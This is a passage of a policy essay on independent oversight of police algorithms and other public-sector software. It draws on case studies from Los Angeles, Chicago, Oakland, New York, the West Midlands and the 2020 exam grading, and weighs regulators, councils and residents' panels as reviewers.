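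Police would probably complain most about delay. Oswald and colleagues would let the regulator authorise a whole class of uses at once and allow emergency use with authorisation afterwards. The harm from delay also varies. In the invented city, if patrols prevent a quarter of the burglaries in their squares, the software with the limit would prevent about 15 more a year than the analysts' maps. Waiting six months would therefore mean seven or eight extra burglaries, a real loss to those households but a modest one compared with the benefit of checking a system that might run for years. Police would have a much stronger case against delay when a tool might find a missing child that evening.

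Review is also difficult because software changes constantly. A patrol forecast takes in new crime reports every day, and no regulator could reapprove it daily, so the approval has to cover a method and a range of results. Police forces may also avoid review by having analysts draw the maps by hand or in a spreadsheet. Those maps distribute patrols too, but nobody reviews them. Oswald and colleagues want the law to define activities instead of technologies. On that principle, a law on patrols could cover any method of dividing them between districts.

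Reformers are most divided over the objection that approval can make an unjust tool respectable. Green observes that if human review worked perfectly, critics would find it even harder to argue that a tool should not exist. The same applies to independent review, because a police force with a certificate can show it to residents who complain. When the European Commission was preparing the AI Act, 62 civil society organisations asked for red lines around several uses, including predictive policing, but the Commission's proposal classed most of these uses as "high-risk" instead. Tests of scientific validity might keep out emotion detection because it does not work, but they would not satisfy these critics, since many opponents of predictive policing would object to it even if it worked perfectly.

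Green proposes deciding what to ban before any agency starts to justify a particular system. A legislature should do this, because a ban is a political judgement about every possible version of a tool. His second stage has the same problem, since a council's vote probably makes a system look more respectable than an expert's certificate does. Big Brother Watch wants the government to halt the expansion of facial recognition until safeguards are in place, because the technology already leads to false accusations. A watchdog set up after the cameras are installed may also find it harder to reject them.

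A ban on patrol software would not end unequal patrols. If Parliament declines to ban the software, residents are better off with a review that can reject it than with no review. Liberty, a civil liberties group, takes a similar position in *Demand Limits on Police AI*. It calls predictive policing algorithms discriminatory, but asks for mandatory independent testing and a ban on systems found to be unsafe or discriminatory.

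### What Flint suggests about public approval

If the public has the final say, it may reject a good system. In Flint, Michigan, community pressure led the city to give up its accurate pipe-finding software. Residents had good reason to distrust officials, who had assured them that contaminated tap water was safe, but some families presumably waited longer for safe pipes as a result of the change.

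The residents may have been right about what they wanted. Suppose a city has 10,000 homes, of which 3,000 have dangerous pipes, and crews can dig at 2,000 homes a year. If the software is right about three-quarters of the homes it sends crews to first, they will find 1,500 dangerous pipes in the first year, compared with about 600 if they dig in no particular order. A mother whose house is low on the list may still want someone to check it, because software that is right about most homes can be wrong about hers. The city could satisfy her and still benefit from the software's accuracy by following its order and promising to dig at every home within five years.

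Flint therefore shows the danger of letting public pressure decide a factual question, such as which method finds more bad pipes. It is weaker evidence against letting the public choose the aims. Everyone in Flint wanted the dangerous pipes gone, so the software affected only the order of the work. Residents of North and South may want different things from the police, and testing the software cannot show who is right.

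Green's proposed procedure also differs from the pressure in Flint, because the agency would have to publish its test results before the decision, and a council could reject the software only at an open meeting with those results in front of it. Councillors could still make the same mistake, but residents would know how it was harming them.

### Regulators, councils and residents' panels

A regulator is the best judge of whether a system works. It can compare 43 police forces, learn from one force's failure before the next one buys the same product, and stop a force that exceeds its limits. But it can't tell the people of North why they should put up with 60 stops a month that find nothing so that others have fewer burglaries, except by pointing to a rule someone else made.

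An elected council has the authority to choose, and it can consider things that a police regulator cannot, such as spending the software budget on youth work. But a majority can place the burden on a minority. If ten of a city's 50 councillors represent North, the other 40 can vote for the plan without a limit and tell their own voters that burglary is down. Equality law would not always prevent this. Politicians could also direct the police for their own purposes. Peter Fahy, a former chief constable whom JUSTICE quotes, worries about a future government ordering a national force to concentrate on a particular racial group. A council should therefore approve the system and its limits, and leave nightly deployment to officers.

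Residents' panels can supply knowledge that the other two lack. People who live in North know whether officers stop the same teenagers every week, and whether their neighbours have given up reporting thefts. Oswald and colleagues argue that surveys cannot supply this knowledge, and that a community committee needs training, time and a role at every stage. For its research on facial recognition, the Home Office used a representative sample of 3,920 adults and also spoke separately to under-represented groups. If one adult in twenty lives in a heavily patrolled district, such a sample would include about 200 of them, too few to describe any particular place.

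A residents' panel would make a poor final decider, because its members answer to nobody and may not represent their neighbours. If the police choose them, they may be the residents who already get on with the police. A panel drawn by lot from the whole city would reproduce the council's majority, and one drawn only from North would leave out the people who lose patrols when North's hours go down. A panel would be more useful with limited powers to add measures to the reviewer's list before testing begins, and to force the council to reopen its decision before the renewal date if residents report a problem that the figures did not show.

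In England and Wales, chief officers now have the final say. They answer to Police and Crime Commissioners, each elected by voters across a whole force area, until the government abolishes and replaces those posts. A commissioner could already ask a chief constable to publish the expected number of stops in each district before buying patrol software, and could make this a condition of political support for the purchase.

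## What has independent review achieved in practice?

Independent reviewers have found serious faults in police software, and police have often dropped the software afterwards. It is much harder to show that the reviews caused this or that residents benefited. The clearest measured improvement comes from Oakland, California, where a federal court could force the police to change and the reviewers were examining officers, not software. Reviewers who could only advise have usually had less effect, even when their advice was good.

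### Los Angeles: a list of offenders and a patrol map

The Los Angeles Police Department answers to a civilian Board of Police Commissioners, which has its own inspector general. In 2018, after campaigners objected to the department's use of predictive policing, the board asked the inspector general, Mark Smith, to examine Operation LASER and the PredPol patrol software. He had the same access to police records as the board, and he could recommend changes but not order them.

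Smith reported in March 2019. One part of LASER was a list of "chronic offenders", which officers compiled with a points system. For several years a man got five points if the police believed he was in a gang, five if he was on parole or probation, and one for each recent "quality contact" with officers. Officers who stopped a man because he was on the list could therefore raise his score. Smith found that staff had chosen people inconsistently, and that 44% of those on the list had at most one arrest for a violent crime.

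He concluded that there was not enough data to tell whether PredPol had helped to reduce crime. The company's founders had reported that crime fell in their own trial, but the department had used the software for more than seven years without keeping records that could confirm or refute that result.

The department suspended the list in August 2018, while Smith was still working. LASER as a whole ended in the spring of 2019 (Grace, 2023, *Exploring algorithmic justice for policing data analytics in the United Kingdom*). The police chief, Michel Moore, ended PredPol in April 2020, citing its cost at a time when the pandemic was straining the city's budget.

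The review deserves much of the credit for the end of LASER, because Smith found faults that justified stopping the program and the department acted during the review and just after it. The campaigners who pressed for the review also deserve some credit. The review's role in ending PredPol is less clear. The inspector general could not show that PredPol worked, which would have made it easier for a chief who needed to save money to cut it, but the chief might have cut it anyway.

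There is also no good evidence about what happened to residents. The department kept using crime data to direct officers, and ending the programme did not guarantee fewer empty stops. No published study seems to have compared stops in the marked places before and after the programme ended.

### Chicago: a risk list and a network of microphones

Chicago's Office of Inspector General is independent of the police department and can demand its records, but it only makes recommendations. It has reviewed two of the department's systems, one that scored people and one that directed officers to particular places.

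The Chicago police created a scoring system, the Strategic Subject List, to identify people likely to shoot someone or be shot. It grew to cover nearly 400,000 people. In January 2020 the city's inspector general published concerns about the list and the model that followed it. The scores were unreliable, the department had not trained officers properly to use them, and it had weak controls over who could see them. The scores could also count against people who had been arrested but never convicted.

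By then the department had already stopped using the scores, on 1 November 2019. The inspector general's inquiries may have hastened that decision. An earlier outside review, published by RAND in 2016, had examined an early version of the list. It found that people on the list were no more likely to become victims of a shooting than similar people who were not, but the police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. The department replied that it had since improved the model, and it kept scoring people for three more years even though RAND's findings were public.

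The other system, SoundThinking's ShotSpotter, detects gunfire. Microphones pick up loud noises, software and the company's staff judge whether they were gunshots, and the police send officers to the spot. Chicago's choice of where to install the microphones was a group-level decision. It put them in 12 of its 22 police districts, mainly on the South and West Sides, where most of the city's Black and Latino residents live.

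In August 2021 the inspector general's office published an analysis of 17 months of police records. ShotSpotter had sent 50,176 alerts for probable gunshots, and officers had recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. They had recorded no such evidence after the rest, which averaged nearly 90 alerts a day.

This doesn't mean that 91% were false alarms, because a gunman may leave no evidence behind and officers had not recorded a result for some alerts. The department argued that the system got officers to victims faster than emergency calls did. But the office also found that some officers had cited frequent alerts in an area as a reason for stopping or searching someone there, so where the city put its microphones could contribute to a resident being searched.

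The city kept the system for three years after the audit. Brandon Johnson promised to end it when he ran for mayor in 2023, and the city turned the microphones off in September 2024, although most of the city council wanted to keep them. The audit gave opponents their best figures and probably helped end the system, but the election decided the outcome. The mayor and the council had the same findings and reached opposite conclusions. They were weighing faster help for shooting victims against the burden on the districts with microphones, and an auditor could not make that judgment for them.

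### The West Midlands committee

Los Angeles and Chicago reviewed systems that were already in use. In England, the Police and Crime Commissioner for the West Midlands and the local police set up a data ethics committee to review projects before launch. Its volunteer members include lawyers, data scientists and community representatives. Marion Oswald, who chairs the committee, studied its published minutes in *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (2022). She acknowledges that her position could make her too supportive.

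The committee considered 18 projects between April 2019 and September 2020. Thirteen came from the force's own data laboratory, four from a national police analytics project and one from the Home Office. The committee depended on the police for information. It had no power to demand documents, open its own investigations, make the force take its advice or audit what happened afterwards.

Its clearest success involved a model called Most Serious Violence, which the national project had built to identify people likely to commit serious violent crimes. At best, 38% of its positive predictions were correct, so officers acting on them would have approached most of those people wrongly. The committee advised against going ahead, partly because of this error rate and partly because the proposal had too few safeguards against coercive responses. The project later withdrew the model over the same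 statistical weakness.

The committee can reasonably claim some credit, because it gave that reason before the withdrawal. But the developers had supplied the 38% figure themselves, so the committee had not uncovered a hidden fault, and they might have given up without its advice. Its claim is slightly stronger because Oswald reports that another force, Thames Valley Police, was still evaluating a different model of violent reoffending, whose positive predictions were right only 21% to 37% of the time. However, evaluating a model is not the same as using it, and two models are too few to prove much.

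The committee deserves less credit for the end of the Community Tension project. The laboratory stopped the project after failing to link reports of tension to later violence, and the committee praised it for stopping.

Members also warned that forecasts of crime hotspots could stigmatise communities, reinforce ethnic stereotypes and appear to confirm past over-policing. They advised the force to decide how it would identify wrong predictions before using any model. This was the right warning for place-based prediction, but when Oswald wrote, members had not yet been able to follow any tool into live use, so they could not see whether it changed any patrols. Because they reviewed tools case by case, they also had no way to judge the combined effect of several tools on one neighbourhood.

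*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) is a later study of the committee. According to Northumbria University, it found that officers who dealt with the committee learned about the technical, legal and ethical sides of AI. One spoke of having their "eyes opened". Officers who understand a tool better may use it more carefully, but this finding does not show that there were fewer wrong predictions or stops that found nothing.

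The committee's role is still advisory. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, he and the chief constable give its advice due consideration and then make their own decisions. The committee also sees only what the police bring to it. In 2025, West Midlands Police supported a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans attending a match in Birmingham, relying on information that Microsoft's Copilot chatbot had made up. Because the committee reviews projects, it is unlikely to hear in time about an officer putting a question to a chatbot.

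### Oakland: a court that could compel

The federal court that has overseen the Oakland police since 2003 had the strongest powers in any of these cases. The oversight began after residents sued the city, accusing a group of officers known as the Riders of beating people and planting evidence, and the city settled by agreeing to a long list of reforms. An independent monitor checks police records against the reforms and reports to the judge. After years of missed deadlines, the court appointed a compliance director who could give the department's leaders orders about the reforms.

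The settlement required officers to keep records of their stops. In 2014 the residents' lawyers brought in Jennifer Eberhardt, a psychologist at Stanford University, as an expert. She and her colleagues analysed about 28,000 stops from 2013 and 2014. Black people made up 28% of Oakland's residents and 60% of those stopped.

The department then changed its rules and training, and it added a question to the form that officers fill in after a stop. Officers had to say whether the stop was based on intelligence, meaning information linking that person to a particular crime. *After 23 Years of Oversight, Oakland’s Police Reform Offers New Hope* (Eberhardt, 2026) reports that stops of Black civilians fell by 43% after the changes. In a 2020 TED talk, Eberhardt gave the period as 2017 to 2018 and said that officers made about 32,000 stops of all kinds in the first year and 19,000 in the second,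 while crime continued to fall.

On those figures, total stops fell by about 41%, so Black people's share of them hardly changed. If Black people had accounted for 60% of stops before the change, they would have accounted for about 58% afterwards. This is a great improvement if the aim is to reduce the burden on Black residents, but almost none if fairness is measured by each group's share of stops.

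Outside review probably deserves substantial credit. The settlement produced the records, and the lawsuit brought in the researchers who analysed them. The fall also came soon after the new question was added to the form. But Eberhardt helped to design the reforms and is not a neutral judge of them. Without a similar city for comparison, nobody can say how much of the fall came from the question and how much from other changes in Oakland at the time.

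Improvement was also slow. The fall came about 15 years after the settlement, and the monitor was still finding faults in 2026. He reported that the department had completed 83% of its most serious internal investigations on time, just short of the required 85%, according to KTVU's *Oakland leaders call for end to 23-year federal police oversight*. In September 2026 the judge was considering whether to end the oversight. Community leaders argued that the city could now supervise its own police, but one activist feared that the police would slip back, and a lawyer for the residents asked for another year of oversight.

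Oakland is evidence that outside review can change human policing. By making officers record a reason for each stop, the monitor changed the practice that residents of heavily patrolled districts complain about most. The monitor was not testing patrol software, and the same method may not work as well on a forecast. But a city could require the same record whether a sergeant or a computer had chosen the street.

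### New York City: audits that few employers publish

New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows that requiring an independent audit does not ensure that one happens. Since July 2023, employers that use such a tool have had to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor must not have helped to build or use the tool, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor.

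The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, using the same kind of ratio as the Danish recruitment study. The employer must publish the ratio, but even if it is far below 0.8, the city's law does not require the employer to stop using the tool or improve it. Candidates would have to rely on ordinary discrimination law.

Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from only 13. The others did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than anything else, or lets it overrule people's conclusions. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters have the final say and that the law, including its requirement for independent review, therefore does not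 apply.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can fine employers up to $1,500 for each repeated violation. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of its enforcement. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, which is unsurprising because candidates are unlikely to complain about software they haven't been told about. Staff misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

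The comptroller did not measure whether the law had made hiring fairer, and there is no good evidence that it has. He had access to the department's files and no stake in its reputation, and he could show that it was missing violations, but he could not make it find them. Violations by police forces could be missed in the same way if a law required the forces to commission audits but relied on residents' complaints for enforcement.

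### The 2020 exam grades: a regulator that ran the algorithm

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, is independent of ministers and normally supervises the exam boards. When the government cancelled exams in 2020, ministers asked Ofqual to keep grades in line with earlier years. Ofqual designed a model, tested it on the previous year's results and had the exam boards apply it. Ofqual was therefore responsible for the system it would otherwise have scrutinised, and its outside advisers could not overrule it.

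Teachers ranked their students in each subject. The model predicted the spread of grades at each school, mostly from its results in the previous three years, and then assigned those grades in order of rank. If nobody at a school had recently got a top grade in physics, its best physics student was unlikely to get one. Very small classes had too few students for the statistics to work, so those students kept the grades their teachers had given them. Teachers tended to grade generously, and private schools had more small classes. The share of students with one of the top two A-level grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and 2 points at comprehensives.

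Students received their results on 13 August. Four days later, after protests and threats of legal action, Ofqual abandoned the model and gave them their teachers' grades instead. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the official body that reviews government statistics, published its findings seven months later, in March 2021, so independent review did not cause the reversal. Students could force it because so many of them got their grades on the same morning, whereas the burden of a patrol map builds up over months.

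Ofqual's legal independence did not help here because Ofqual ran the system itself, and what mattered was whether anyone outside Ofqual could stop it. A police technology regulator that built its own forecasting tool would have the same problem.

### England and Wales in 2026

No outside body has reviewed a British patrol system in the way the inspectors general reviewed systems in Los Angeles and Chicago. The New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports that each force still largely decides for itself how to buy, test and use AI. PoliceAI is meant to make this more consistent.

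Statewatch reports that of the 70 uses of AI on the PROBabLE Futures researchers' list, at least 27 are in active use and another 27 have been through trials. The rest are experiments or have an unknown status. Some of the tools predict burglaries. Campaigners sometimes say that more than 70 tools are in use, which overstates what the list shows. The researchers may have missed some tools, since they had to compile the list from outside.

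William Webster, the biometrics commissioner, says that police forces are acquiring powerful technology without fully understanding what it can do. His office found "no evidence" that forces follow the national model for deciding what to buy. The commissioner can report this publicly, which is useful, but he cannot cancel a purchase.

Having a review body may mean little in practice, as the case of Avon and Somerset Police shows. The force and Bristol City Council built models that gave adults and children risk scores, using a database covering more than 90% of the city's population. The force said a dedicated ethics group reviewed its AI. In *Police use of AI*, a post for the campaign group Liberty, Cardoso (2026) writes that the ethics group had not met by 2023 because the force had not identified a model that raised ethical issues. Two of the models ran for years before they were shut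 down as inaccurate. A group that meets only when the force sees a problem cannot find problems the force has missed.

The ICO has much stronger powers. It can demand information and order an organisation to stop using personal data. *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards*, by Fraser Sampson, who once held Webster's post, summarises what the ICO found when it reviewed police facial recognition. One force had no policy framework for using images from the national police database. Another was keeping custody photographs of people it had never charged for longer than the rules allow. Others could not fully account for the risks to people's rights.

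Sampson points out that much of what the ICO asked for was already a legal requirement. More than 14 years ago, a High Court judge told the Metropolitan Police to revise its policy on keeping custody photographs within months, not years. The ICO has now criticised a different force, which had the same 14 years to learn from that ruling. It is too early to know whether the ICO's reviews will work better. They also concern how police handle data about individuals, so even fully successful reviews would not show whether a district was getting too many patrols.

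In London, the Metropolitan Police's lead on facial recognition says the force uses the technology under "independent oversight". A November report by Marina Ahmad, a member of the London Assembly, describes the bodies outside the force as largely advisory and rarely able to compel it or stop it, according to LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'*. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a body can be independent and still have little power. Ahmad credits the force with substantial internal rules, but notes that it can relax them whenever it likes.

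Two recent interventions deal with officers' use of chatbots. According to Thorne's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, the head of PoliceAI told forces in the autumn to pause some uses of generative AI, such as preparing court statements. The police conduct watchdog, the IOPC, has urged chiefs to review their policies and is investigating two cases of alleged gross misconduct. These steps may protect defendants from invented evidence, but they do nothing about a patrol map that works as its designers intended.

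Parliament's Home Affairs Committee also opened an inquiry on 25 November into whether new police technology is delivering its promised benefits (*New inquiry*, 2026). Its members could ask police forces for the figures needed to answer this, including how many stops in each district turn up nothing.

Cambridgeshire has the newest local body, an advisory panel on AI. In September, Elworthy (2026) reported in *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough* that the county's police had used live facial recognition for the first time in Peterborough and scanned 56,000 faces. The panel had held a session by mid-November, according to the Cambridgeshire Police and Crime Commissioner's *Pioneering AI Ethics Panel held to ensure responsible use of technology*. Elworthy (2026), in *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI*, reports that it was created amid concerns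 about transparency, fairness and public trust. Any doubts its members raise about the cameras will come after the first deployments.

The commissioner, Darryl Preston, had advertised in August for experts in data science, law, security and safeguarding, and for people who could speak for the community. The panel will give independent advice, and his office will record its feedback and follow up any actions. Members can help to rewrite the draft terms of reference, so they could ask for what the West Midlands committee lacked, such as access to records and a right to check what the force did with their advice. They could also borrow from Bedfordshire's draft for a similar panel, which provides for quarterly meetings and published minutes and gives police representatives no vote, according to the Bedfordshire Police and Crime Commissioner.

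There is no evidence yet of what the Cambridgeshire panel has changed, but the panel is still new. Its future is also uncertain, because the government plans to abolish the commissioners who set up both it and the West Midlands committee. Oswald warned that the West Midlands committee could disappear if politics or funding changed.
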